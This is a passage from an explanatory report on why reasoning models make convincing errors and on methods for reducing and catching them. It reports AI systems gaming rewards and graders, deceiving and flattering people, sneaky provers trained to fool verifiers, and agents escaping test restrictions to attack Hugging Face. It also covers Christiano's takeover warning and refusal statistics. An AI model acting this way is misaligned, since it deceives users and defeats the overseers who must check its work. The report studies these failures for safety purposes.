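Forward correction needs only the false rejection rate, *r*. It gives accepted answers a weight of *r* and rejected answers a weight of *r* − 1, here +0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for right answers and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for wrong ones. Training therefore discourages wrong answers and, on average, neither encourages nor discourages right ones, which shifts the model towards right answers. To estimate *r* during training, the researchers sent a random 10% of rejected answers to a second,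 lightweight verifier.

With a real rule-based checker, forward correction raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points compared with training on uncorrected rewards. It helped far more in an artificial test where false rejections depended on the answer's format. Accuracy in that test was 31.9% with forward correction, 17.6% without it and 20.3% before training.

These methods assume that a verifier is equally likely to misjudge any wrong answer, and equally likely to misjudge any right one. Errors in answer keys violate this assumption because they depend on the question. Zhu and Kang found that only correcting the labels worked. When half the labels were wrong, forward correction did not reliably help, even when given the true error rates. Four other modifications of the algorithm did no better, and all five left models 3.1 to 7.3 points behind those trained on correct labels. On the database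 questions, models trained with forward correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points behind.

The assumption also fails if the verifier's mistakes depend on how an answer is written. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their correction leaves a bias in that case, and Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against errors that a model can learn to trigger. Occasional access to a perfect verifier is a stronger remedy. In the arithmetic experiments, using one at every tenth step overcame most plateaus, but preventing collapse required one at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

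### Do the remaining errors convince people?

Studies in this literature rarely measure whether a person would believe the model's wrong answers. The results that Gupta and Joshi tabulate are all accuracies, rewards or rates of cheating. Their proposed standards for future studies include measuring a verifier's false acceptance rate on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. That would help, but it would show only whether the verifier had become more likely to accept wrong answers.

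The omission could hide an effect as large as the ones researchers do measure. In the experiment with 40% of rewards flipped, wrong answers rose from about 24 to 28 per 100. A reader who accepts half of all wrong answers would believe 14 of them instead of 12. The reader would also have believed about 14 if there had still been 24 wrong answers but they had become convincing enough for the reader to accept 58% of them, and in that case the benchmark score would not have changed.

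Collapse is less likely to produce convincing errors than it may seem, because empty answers can earn reward from a verifier but don't fool people. Errors are more likely to deceive people if the feature that earns the reward also persuades readers, as with rewards based on human approval. One of the surveyed studies hints at this: a model rewarded for individual reasoning steps lost 43% of its gain in reward when its answers were rephrased. Much of the gain evidently came from wording, though the study did not test whether people found that wording persuasive.

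Weak tests are a more worrying case because, as Zhang points out, the wrong programs that pass them look like honest attempts. In the 2024 experiment on unintended sophistry, a similar reward led evaluators to accept more wrong programs while correctness barely changed. Zhang found that accuracy hardly suffered, but evaluators might still accept more of the wrong programs. Programmers could settle this by reviewing wrong programs from both sets of models for the same exercises, without knowing which tests had supplied the rewards.

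## Are the errors of reasoning models different from those of other models?

The errors of reasoning models differ from those of other models mostly in degree. Reasoning models usually make fewer mistakes and more often keep a correct answer when someone challenges it, but some are less likely to answer "I don't know" when they lack the answer. How often they do so can differ between two reasoning models by more than reasoning training has been shown to change it. Whether fewer but better-hidden mistakes are safer depends on how people use the model.

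### Admitting ignorance

The June 2026 study *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* compares small open reasoning models, grouped by training route, with ordinary models of the same size. One test uses questions about events between August and December 2025, after every model's training data ended, so a good model should usually decline to answer. Another uses questions about whether someone acted wrongly in a harmless everyday situation, which a good model should answer.

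| Models | Declined questions about late 2025 | Declined harmless ethics questions | Ethics questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5% | 0.5% | 59.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 16.7% | 15.8% | 53.3% |
| Distilled | 8.2% | 32.0% | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuned on traces | 77.4% | 82.7% | 25.7% |

Reinforcement learning and distillation were associated with worse judgement about when to answer. Models trained with these methods declined fewer questions whose answers they could not have known, and more questions that they could have answered.

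The models fine-tuned on traces look cautious because they had mostly stopped answering, even when their training data covered the question. They declined 73.6% of questions about 2023, which the data did cover, and answered almost no questions from that year correctly. The distilled models also learned by imitating traces, yet they declined the fewest questions about late 2025, so imitation doesn't make every model decline more often.

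The groups do not cleanly separate the training methods, because the reinforcement-learning group includes DeepScaleR-1.5B, which was trained from a distilled model. The largest model in the study also has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models.

Results for larger models are mixed. HalluHard, a benchmark from February 2026, has 950 opening questions about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more questions. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, GPT-5.2 Thinking gave false information in 53.8% of cases without web search, compared with 71.8% for the earlier GPT-5. But DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary chat model. Reasoning helped overall, though models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers, with more claims that could be wrong.

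Earlier studies found different effects of training on false statements. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2025 study in which imitation followed by reinforcement learning reduced false statements, while either stage alone increased them. Another study from that year found that reinforcement learning often increased false statements even after imitation. The models in those studies are now old, and the conflicting results are mainly useful as a warning against treating "reasoning training" as a single method.

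### The same ability, different honesty

AA-Omniscience, a test run by the company Artificial Analysis, shows how much current models differ. It has 6,000 hard factual questions, and models have no access to search. Its "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because it excludes the questions a model answers correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none, as bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026) explains.

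In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on this test, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, so it answered 37 of every 100 questions wrongly (43 × 0.86). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 had hallucination rates of 50% and 36%. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that Grok 4.20 had set a record low of 22% a month earlier, although it was well behind the leading models in general ability.

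By November, a model could answer many questions correctly and seldom guess at the rest. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that this rate was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. If the updated test still defines the rate the same way, Gemini 4 Carbon gave at most 55 × 0.042 = 2.3 wrong answers per 100 questions. If the rate now covers all questions, it gave 4.2. Either figure is a small fraction of GPT-5.5's 37, though the two models took different versions of the test.

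Training a model to reason therefore does not inevitably make it answer even when it doesn't know. That habit matters for convincing errors because "I don't know" is the one warning sign that readers need no skill to recognize.

### Holding an answer under pressure

In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, the researchers challenged it eight times. They asked whether it was sure, insulted it, claimed to be experts, said most people disagreed or suggested a particular wrong answer.

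Eight of the nine models were more consistent than GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training, on a score that penalises early lapses most. The differences were small to moderate, between 0.12 and 0.40 standard deviations. The reasoning models differed greatly from one another, as these four show:

| Model | Correct at first | Stayed correct through all eight challenges |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 621 | 591 (95%) |
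| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 545 (94%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 383 (60%) |
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 317 (48%) |

Claude 4.5 answered the most questions correctly but was also the most likely to change its correct answers when challenged. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was among the most effective challenges for every model, while claiming expertise had little effect.

GPT-4o is being compared with models released a year or more later, so general progress may explain some of its disadvantage. The earlier comparison of Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on and off is fairer, and there too the model changed its answer less often with reasoning. However, Li and colleagues challenged only correct answers, so their experiment cannot distinguish a model that stands by correct answers from one that also defends its mistakes.

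### Are reasoning models overconfident?

Li and colleagues conclude that long reasoning makes models overconfident, because their confidence averaged 93.5% and hardly differed between right and wrong answers. This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because of how they measured confidence. They had the model end with "The correct answer: X" and took the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the five parts of that phrase:

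confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅)^(1/5)

Only the last part, the letter, depends on the question. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 to each of the other four parts and 0.25 to each of four possible letters. Its confidence is then (1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.25)^(1/5), or about 76%, so a blind guess would look fairly confident. The scores in the experiment ran from 75% to 100%, almost exactly the range this formula gives between a blind guess and certainty.

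The formula doesn't explain why confidence was so bad at separating right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the analysis seems to rest mainly on GPT-5.1, which was right in about 98.5% of follow-up rounds, so there were few wrong answers to detect. That accuracy is also higher than the average confidence, which is underconfidence.

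Li and colleagues suggest that writing a long justification makes a model unduly certain of its answer, but they did not test this by measuring the same model with its reasoning switched off. For ordinary models, they relied on their own earlier work, in which confidence tracked correctness well. The results are a good reason not to rely on this particular confidence score, but they don't establish that reasoning caused the problem.

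### Right once is not right every time

A model can also be unreliable without anyone putting pressure on it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

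Much of this drop follows from simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). A single success is therefore a poor guide to how reliably a model will handle thousands of similar tasks.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would look absurd, so these errors are unconvincing, at least if someone checks the answers. They also don't seem to come from too much reasoning. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much more on questions about text and symbols than on questions about images.

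### When fewer errors do more harm

A stronger model can mislead its user less often even if its errors are harder to spot, but only if other things stay equal. Suppose an older model gets 30 of every 100 answers wrong and its user accepts 40% of those, while a stronger model gets 10 wrong and its user accepts 65% of them. The user then accepts 12 errors per 100 answers from the older model and 6.5 from the stronger one.

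The total is a product of three numbers:

accepted errors = number of answers × error rate × false acceptance rate

| Situation | Answers | Wrong answers | Accepted | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 100 | 30 | 40% | 12 |
| Stronger model | 100 | 10 | 65% | 6.5 |
| Stronger model, nobody checks | 100 | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Stronger model, twice the use | 200 | 20 | 65% | 13 |
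| Stronger model, 25% more use, nobody checks | 125 | 12.5 | 100% | 12.5 |

The benefit disappears if people ask the stronger model about 85% more questions (12 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 1.85). Less checking alone can't reverse the result in this example, because the stronger model makes only 10 errors, fewer than the 12 that go unnoticed with the weaker model. But if nobody checks the stronger model's answers, a 20% increase in use is enough to cancel the benefit.

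The harm done by each error matters in the same way as the amount of use. If people ask the same number of questions and check the answers as carefully, the stronger model does more harm overall only if the average accepted error is more than 1.85 times as harmful as before. This could happen if people trust the model with more important decisions, or if the obvious mistakes it no longer makes were mostly trivial.

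Several modest changes can together raise the total harm above the older model's, even if none of them would alone. If use rises by 30%, the false acceptance rate rises to 80% and each accepted error does 20% more harm, the total harm is equivalent to 1.3 × 8 × 1.2 ≈ 12.5 of the older model's accepted errors, slightly more than the original 12.

It therefore matters how quickly errors become harder to catch. The judge in the study by Zhou and colleagues accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong solutions and 83% of a stronger one's. At those rates, the stronger model gets fewer errors past the judge only if it makes less than about 39% as many mistakes as the weak one (32 ÷ 83). There are no comparable figures for people, who may respond quite differently.

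### The case that these are familiar problems

Two old ideas can explain most of the evidence without assuming anything special about reasoning models. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists studied in pilots long before reasoning models existed. The other is that people and programs learn to game any measure that determines their reward.

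Ordinary models produce similar effects, as the exam experiment, the study by Zhou and colleagues and the 2024 work on unintended sophistry all showed.

Some errors go uncaught for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a March 2026 paper on why service workers fail to validate AI-generated content. The main reason was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. Better management could fix that whichever model the workers used.

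Long-run arithmetic also supports this side. If 40% of errors are accepted, that share can rise by at most a factor of 2.5, to 100%, while the error rate can keep falling. If models continue to improve, the number of accepted errors per 100 answers must eventually fall, however persuasive the remaining errors are.

### The case that capability removes the warning signs

People who can't solve a problem themselves check an answer by looking for signs of error, such as a contradiction, an arithmetic slip or a source that doesn't exist. The worry is that as models improve, these signs disappear faster than the errors do. This way of checking would then stop working without any warning to the checker.

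On HalluHard's research questions, for example, web search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's references that failed a check from 38.6% to 7%, a fall of about four-fifths. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell by only about two-thirds, from 83.9% to 29.5%. A reader can check in seconds whether a paper exists, but has to read it to check whether it supports a claim. In the medical audit, likewise, the student model's wording stayed about as cautious as before while more of its statements became false.

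Omissions are even harder to notice. Axios reports that in a Yale School of Medicine study, AI-written clinical notes often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. Questioning the model may not help either. Axios also describes a Harvard study in which consultants tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The harder they pushed, the more the model responded with flattery and other persuasion.

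Users may also stop verifying answers once a model is right often enough, as Axios suggests. A reviewer who finds an error in every third answer has a reason to stay alert, but one who finds an error a month may not. Improving a model could therefore raise the false acceptance rate in two ways, by making errors harder to spot and people less watchful.

This case is convincing about capable models in general but less so about reasoning training, because the errors of an equally capable ordinary model might be just as hard to spot. The distinction matters little to a hospital choosing a system today, since the most capable models available are reasoning models. It matters more to developers, who would be fixing the wrong thing if they shortened or removed the reasoning and the errors stayed just as hard to see.

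### Models that seek high scores

The errors described so far have been accidents that a check may or may not catch. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, warned of something worse in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) includes the lectures and a summary by the interviewer, Rob Wiblin.

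Christiano argues that rewarding high scores in training could produce a model that pursues the score itself. According to Wiblin's summary, models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores, and penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* reports that, in the next step of the argument, a system comes to treat restrictions and the people who impose them as obstacles. Christiano sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", meaning that AI systems would control what happens on Earth and people could not stop them.

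This differs from ordinary mistakes in two ways. First, whether a model misremembers a fact doesn't depend on whether anyone will check it, but a model that seeks approval has an incentive to cut corners where checking is weak. Second, the false acceptance rate in the calculation would rise because the model was working to get its errors accepted. Measuring the rate with planted errors would underestimate it, since nobody chose those errors to get past the reviewer.

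Harm can also occur without anyone believing a wrong answer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test escaped their restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fakti.bg reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, dividing up the work and sharing information. In a summary, Wiblin acknowledges that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to take over.

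An experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic suggests that score-seeking is real but may be limited. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, they trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them flawed or impossible. The model cheated freely on graded tasks but otherwise behaved as well as the normal version, refusing to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It misbehaved in these ways only when a prompt told it that it would be graded and its surroundings included a visible grader.

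This is narrower than emergent misalignment, in which bad training examples affected answers to unrelated questions. It is more reassuring for someone who asks a chatbot about a rash than for companies that give agents work with tests to pass or targets to meet, because that work resembles the graded tasks on which the model cheated.

Christiano's timing is a personal judgement, and he says he has no quantitative model behind it. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The claim about training can be right even if the forecast is wrong. It also affects how people catch errors, because Christiano expects that they will soon struggle to follow much of AI development and will have to rely on AI to review other AI, as he told reporters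 in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. A reviewing model trained for high scores could have the same fault as the model it reviews.

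## Which training and testing methods reduce convincing errors?

Rewarding models for sound reasoning steps reduces how often they reach right answers through bad reasoning, and a capable critic can help a judge reject more wrong answers. Computer-checked proof comes closest to ruling out convincing errors, but it works only for claims that can be stated formally. Most of the evidence for the other methods comes from tests on mathematics and code in which language models, rather than people, acted as judges.

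### Marking the reasoning against a rubric

Correcting for a verifier's known error rates can compensate for noisy answer checking, but the reward still doesn't depend on the reasoning steps. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) scored the steps as well. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base with an answer-only reward, and four annotators looked for flaws in its solutions that reached the right answer.

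One common flaw, called the "miracle step", is a jump to the correct result without a valid derivation. In an olympiad problem about pairs of functions, the model tried two pairs, which both failed. It then wrote down the correct pair, checked it for n = 1 and declared it the only solution. Other solutions reached the right answer by luck, as when someone cancels the two 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4.

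Miracle steps may come from memory. When the researchers made the model answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation.

To discourage such jumps, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme, or rubric, for each problem. A rubric might require a solution to show that a divisor isn't zero, or to prove a pattern instead of checking a few cases. A small model trained on Gemini's marks then scored each solution from 0 to 10, and this score replaced the answer-only reward.

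The best result came from the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition. Each trained model had 1,024 attempts per problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt combined the right answer with sound reasoning. The model trained with the answer-only reward solved 26.7% of the problems, and the one trained with rubrics solved 62.6%. A user normally sees one answer rather than the best of 1,024, so the change in the number of flawed solutions with right answers is more informative:

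| Flaw | Answer-only reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Condition not checked | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Error that did not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The last kind of flaw became more common, probably because the model wrote fuller derivations and had more chances to make mistakes. Gemini both wrote the rubrics and counted the flaws, but a comparison with human graders found no bias towards the rubric-trained model.

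Rubrics can't catch a flaw that neither the rubric nor the scorer covers, and 17.6% of the test solutions that received full marks were flawed. The scorer also stayed fixed while the model changed, so a longer training run might teach the model to satisfy the rubric without reasoning soundly.

### Filtering by step scores

A general step scorer needs no rubric, but a model can learn to exploit it. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) added step scores to the answer reward when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model learned to write long, repetitive steps that raised its average step score. Its accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% when trained on answers alone.

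The alternative, PROF, uses the step scores only to choose which attempts the model learns from. The model writes more attempts than training uses, and PROF keeps the correct ones with the highest average step scores, along with a balanced number of incorrect ones. The reward still depends only on the answer. Accuracy with PROF reached 51.7%.

The filter should remove solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. One such solution, to a puzzle about finding a counterfeit coin, gives the correct number of weighings, two. The coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, and the solution starts by weighing the first two against the last two. The sides would differ even if every coin were genuine, so this weighing can't support the deductions that follow.

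Claude classified 26% of the untrained model's right answers as resting on flawed reasoning. PROF filtered out 66% of those, but it discarded half of all the right answers in that test, so random filtering would have removed about 50% of the flawed ones. About 18% of the answers that PROF kept still had flawed reasoning (26.28% × 34.12% ÷ 50%).

Claude found flaws in 6% of right answers from the model trained with PROF and 8% from the model trained on answers alone. Most of the drop from 26% therefore seems to have come from ordinary reinforcement learning, although the earlier figure may come from a different set of problems.

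PROF can't catch a flawed step that the step scorer scores highly. It also ranks responses with right answers against one another, so if all of them contain flawed steps, it still keeps the least flawed.

Both studies examined flawed reasoning behind right answers. Neither tested whether the models' wrong answers became more or less convincing. A model that has learned to justify every step may make fewer mistakes, but its wrong answers may also have fewer visible gaps.

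### Tying confidence to correctness

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a reliable warning. Chen and colleagues warned about convincing errors and introduced a method, CASPO, meant to make a model less confident in its wrong steps.

They measured confidence by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

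If two words are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If one has a probability of 95% and the other 5%, the entropy is 0.20. CASPO averages the entropy over the words of a step and counts a low average as high confidence.

CASPO builds its training data by having a second model assess each step. Correct, high-confidence steps are left out. If a step is correct but low-confidence, CASPO pairs it with a competing step and trains the model to prefer the correct one. If a step is wrong, the model being trained learns to prefer the second model's version.

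The best calibration result comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. A calibration error of 0.081 is an average gap of about 8 percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 0.184 |
| Ordinary preference training | 71.2% | 0.142 |
| CASPO | 76.6% | 0.081 |

Before training, the average entropy was almost the same for correct steps (0.38) and wrong ones (0.42). Afterwards, it was 0.22 for correct steps and 0.88 for wrong ones. A developer could use this difference to flag doubtful steps, and Chen and colleagues used it to abandon doubtful lines of reasoning before the model reached an answer.

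The paper also reports how abandoning doubtful lines of reasoning affected three models on five benchmarks outside mathematics. In all 15 cases, the new score is within a tenth of a point of 1.05 times the old one. Separate measurements would hardly ever produce such a regular pattern, so the method needs independent replication.

CASPO can't correct a mistake that the second model shares. If the second model marks a false step as correct, training makes the model being trained more confident in that step. In the experiments, the second model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which is closely related to two of the three main models.

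Making a model's internal confidence more informative also helps readers only if the product displays it. In one model's traces, self-checking phrases such as "Wait" became less common or levelled off during training. Readers could therefore see fewer signs of doubt even as the model's internal confidence becomes more informative.

### Training a model to be checkable

Prover-verifier games train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A helpful prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a sneaky prover learns to write wrong solutions that fool it. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

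Ideally, the verifier accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejects every wrong solution. The sneaky prover is essential because it exposes the verifier's weaknesses, which the next round of training can correct.

The researchers also tested people who had limited time to check solutions. As training continued, these people became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, which is direct evidence that training can make reasoning easier for people to check. But they became less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's, so the same procedure also produced a model that was better at misleading people.

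Training for checkability reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the original method reached about 60% accuracy on school mathematics, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They attribute the loss mainly to training one model both to find the answer and to present it in a way that a weak verifier would accept. They add that the lack of room to reason before writing the solution may also have contributed.

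Their version uses separate models to solve the problem and to make the solution checkable. The solver is trained only to get answers right. The translator then rewrites the solver's solution in a checkable form and must keep its answer. A sneaky translator is still trained to convince the verifier that wrong answers are right.

Kim and Lee tested this on school mathematics, with Llama-2-7B as solver and translator and a smaller Qwen model as verifier. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained with the ordinary game. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

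The translator must preserve the solver's answer, so it can't catch the solver's mistakes. When the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the problems, the translator makes the wrong answer presentable, and only the verifier can catch the error.

The training reward reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a convincing explanation of a wrong answer still gets a higher reward than an unconvincing one. When the solver's answer is wrong, the translator loses 2 points if the verifier rates its explanation less convincing than the average of four attempts, but at most about 1.7 points if the verifier rates it more convincing than average.

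### Adding a critic

In debate, a second model can challenge an answer before a judge accepts it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a proposer, a critic and a weaker judge. The proposer answers the question and defends its answer. The critic may agree or disagree, unlike the writer of a two-sided explanation, who must argue both sides.

The paper tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. The table converts the paper's figures to approximate false acceptance rates.

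| Proposer and judge | Task | Answer alone | With proposer's defence | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 64% | 61% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 35% | 49% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 41% | 70% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 32% | 38% | 43% |

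On the grid puzzles, the proposer's defence made judges accept more wrong answers, and adding a critic removed much or all of that increase. Opus 4.5 still accepted slightly more wrong answers with debate than with the answer alone, but debate cut the share of right answers it rejected from about 35% to about 1%.

Debate didn't help the last two pairs. Elasky and colleagues conclude that, for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge must check the critic's objections. In both pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also did less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. When its verdict was correct, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking 82% of the time with the proposer's defence, but 31% of the time with debate.

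One program printed 4 when the input was 0, but it should have printed 1. The critic pointed out that the program would fail on this input. The judge incorrectly replied that the program had a special rule for 0 and approved it with 99% confidence.

The benefit also depends on the judge and its instructions. For the first pair, the judge's overall score was higher than when it heard only the proposer's defence, but simpler instructions halved this improvement. Replacing the judge with a model as strong as the debaters cut the improvement to about a quarter, because the stronger judge needed less help. A single critique worked as well as several rounds of argument.

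Debate can't catch an error if the critic and the judge both accept the proposer's way of looking at the problem. On grid puzzles, 89% to 100% of false acceptances happened because the judge adopted the proposer's rule and followed its worked examples instead of testing the rule independently. Critics made the same mistake in 85% to 100% of their wrong endorsements. These percentages come from a language model's review of the transcripts, and no person has checked that review.

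In one puzzle, the proposer's grid had 165 wrong cells. The proposer claimed that the output was four copies of the input, some of them flipped. After hearing only this defence, the judge checked the cells the proposer had cited and approved the answer, although one of the puzzle's examples contradicted the claim. In the debate on the same puzzle, the judge compared the claim with all the examples and rejected the answer.

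With only five pairs, the explanation for when debate works is still a hypothesis. The researchers also did not train a model on the judges' verdicts, so they have not shown that better verdicts lead to fewer convincing errors.

### Proof that a computer can check

Fluent writing can't get a flawed formal proof accepted, because a program checks the logic. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author states a theorem and its proof in code. A small program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and results already proved. It can check proofs far too long for anyone to read.

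Lean has checked the central claims of two major mathematical results from late 2026. One concerns the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices. Decades of research had lowered the best known upper bound to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, with the exponent formalised in Lean. Such a check is especially valuable for a surprising result because it does not depend on what researchers expect.

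The other is the disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which had been a major open problem about four-dimensional spaces. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) reports that an OpenAI model produced the disproof and that the main result is proved in Lean.

Lean can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one its author meant to prove. For natural numbers, for example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula copied carelessly from a textbook may mean something different. People still have to read the theorem and its definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof. Lean also doesn't check any accompanying explanation in ordinary language.

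Most medical and legal claims can't be formally verified because they depend on facts and judgements that no set of axioms can settle. A program can check that a dose follows from a patient's weight, but not that someone recorded the weight correctly or that the drug suits the patient. It can count the days to a filing deadline, but it can't prove that a court will excuse a delay.

Even experts often can't supply a reliable answer key. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, collects expert reviews of model-written reasoning in medicine, law, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Its medical part includes 319 exam questions, most chosen because GPT-4 had answered them wrongly. Two clinicians answered each question with internet access, taking a median of 29 minutes. Neither clinician gave the official answer to 97 of the questions.

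On the remaining questions, a single clinician accepted about 56% of the flawed model answers and 92% of the correct ones. Three lawyers reviewed each of 522 sentences from model-written legal arguments. For about a fifth of the sentences, one lawyer objected and the other two did not, so a proof checker would have no agreed verdict to reproduce.

### A test plan for developers

The writer assembled the following plan, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Only the advice to compare the critic with the judge comes directly from Elasky and colleagues. The writer inferred the other steps, the sample sizes and the decision rules from the evidence.

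1. Check the questions before testing the model. Choose tasks from the intended use, have at least two experts agree on each answer, and report how many questions they could not settle. Elasky and colleagues flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a popular programming benchmark. In their earlier work on it, judges had seemed to accept 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced this difference to faulty task descriptions and tests.

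2. Score the steps as well as the answers. Experts should review a random sample that includes sound solutions, so that the developer can measure false alarms. They should also name each flaw, because Recchia and colleagues found that models with similar skill at recognising flawed solutions could differ greatly at identifying the error. Right conclusions need particular attention. In one programming test, experts identified the reference error in 60% of flawed explanations overall, but in only 26% of those that reached the right conclusion. Some of that gap may reflect disagreement about what counted as the error.

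3. Measure false acceptance with real users. Assign them at random to see either the answer alone or exactly what the product will display, and give them as much time as they would have at work. Use the model's own mistakes, mixed with right answers. If 100 people in each group judge four wrong answers and four right ones, the developer gets 400 judgements of wrong answers per group, about four times as many as in the exam experiment. Treat that as a minimum, because each person supplies several of the judgements. Report how often users reject right answers too, or a display that makes them distrust everything will look safe.

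4. Use fresh judges. A judge model that supplied rewards or filtered the training data should not also approve the release, because the model may have learned its weaknesses. Choose judges from other developers and keep their instructions from the training team. Before adding a critic, test on a small set of questions with known answers whether it recognises errors better than the judge does alone. Then read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's objections.

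5. Retest every new version. Compare users' acceptance of wrong answers on questions that both the old and the new model got wrong, so that differences in difficulty don't distort the result. Add harder questions as these shared mistakes become rare. Before seeing the results, set a maximum false acceptance rate for any use that relies on people to catch errors. Repeat the user test if the display or the intended users change, even if the model stays the same.

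The last step takes more work as models improve. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, a developer needs about 2,500 questions to find 50 errors. Showing each error to eight people in each group would give 400 judgements per group, but the result would still depend heavily on those 50 errors. The developer should collect new errors for each release and report how much the acceptance rate varies from error to error.

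## How should people oversee these models in high-risk uses?

Professionals should form their own view of a high-risk decision before they see the model's answer, then check any disagreement against evidence that did not come from the model. Trials show that professionals often follow wrong advice from AI, even after training in how to use it. No review procedure has yet removed this effect. Most of the trials used ordinary language models or simpler prediction software, so they are only indirect evidence about reasoning models.

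To catch a convincing error, a reviewer needs enough knowledge to judge the answer, time to check it, independent evidence and the authority to reject it. The review can fail if any one of these is missing. An expert who reads only the model's explanation won't see facts that it leaves out, and a junior employee who spots the error may let it stand if overriding the software requires a manager's permission.

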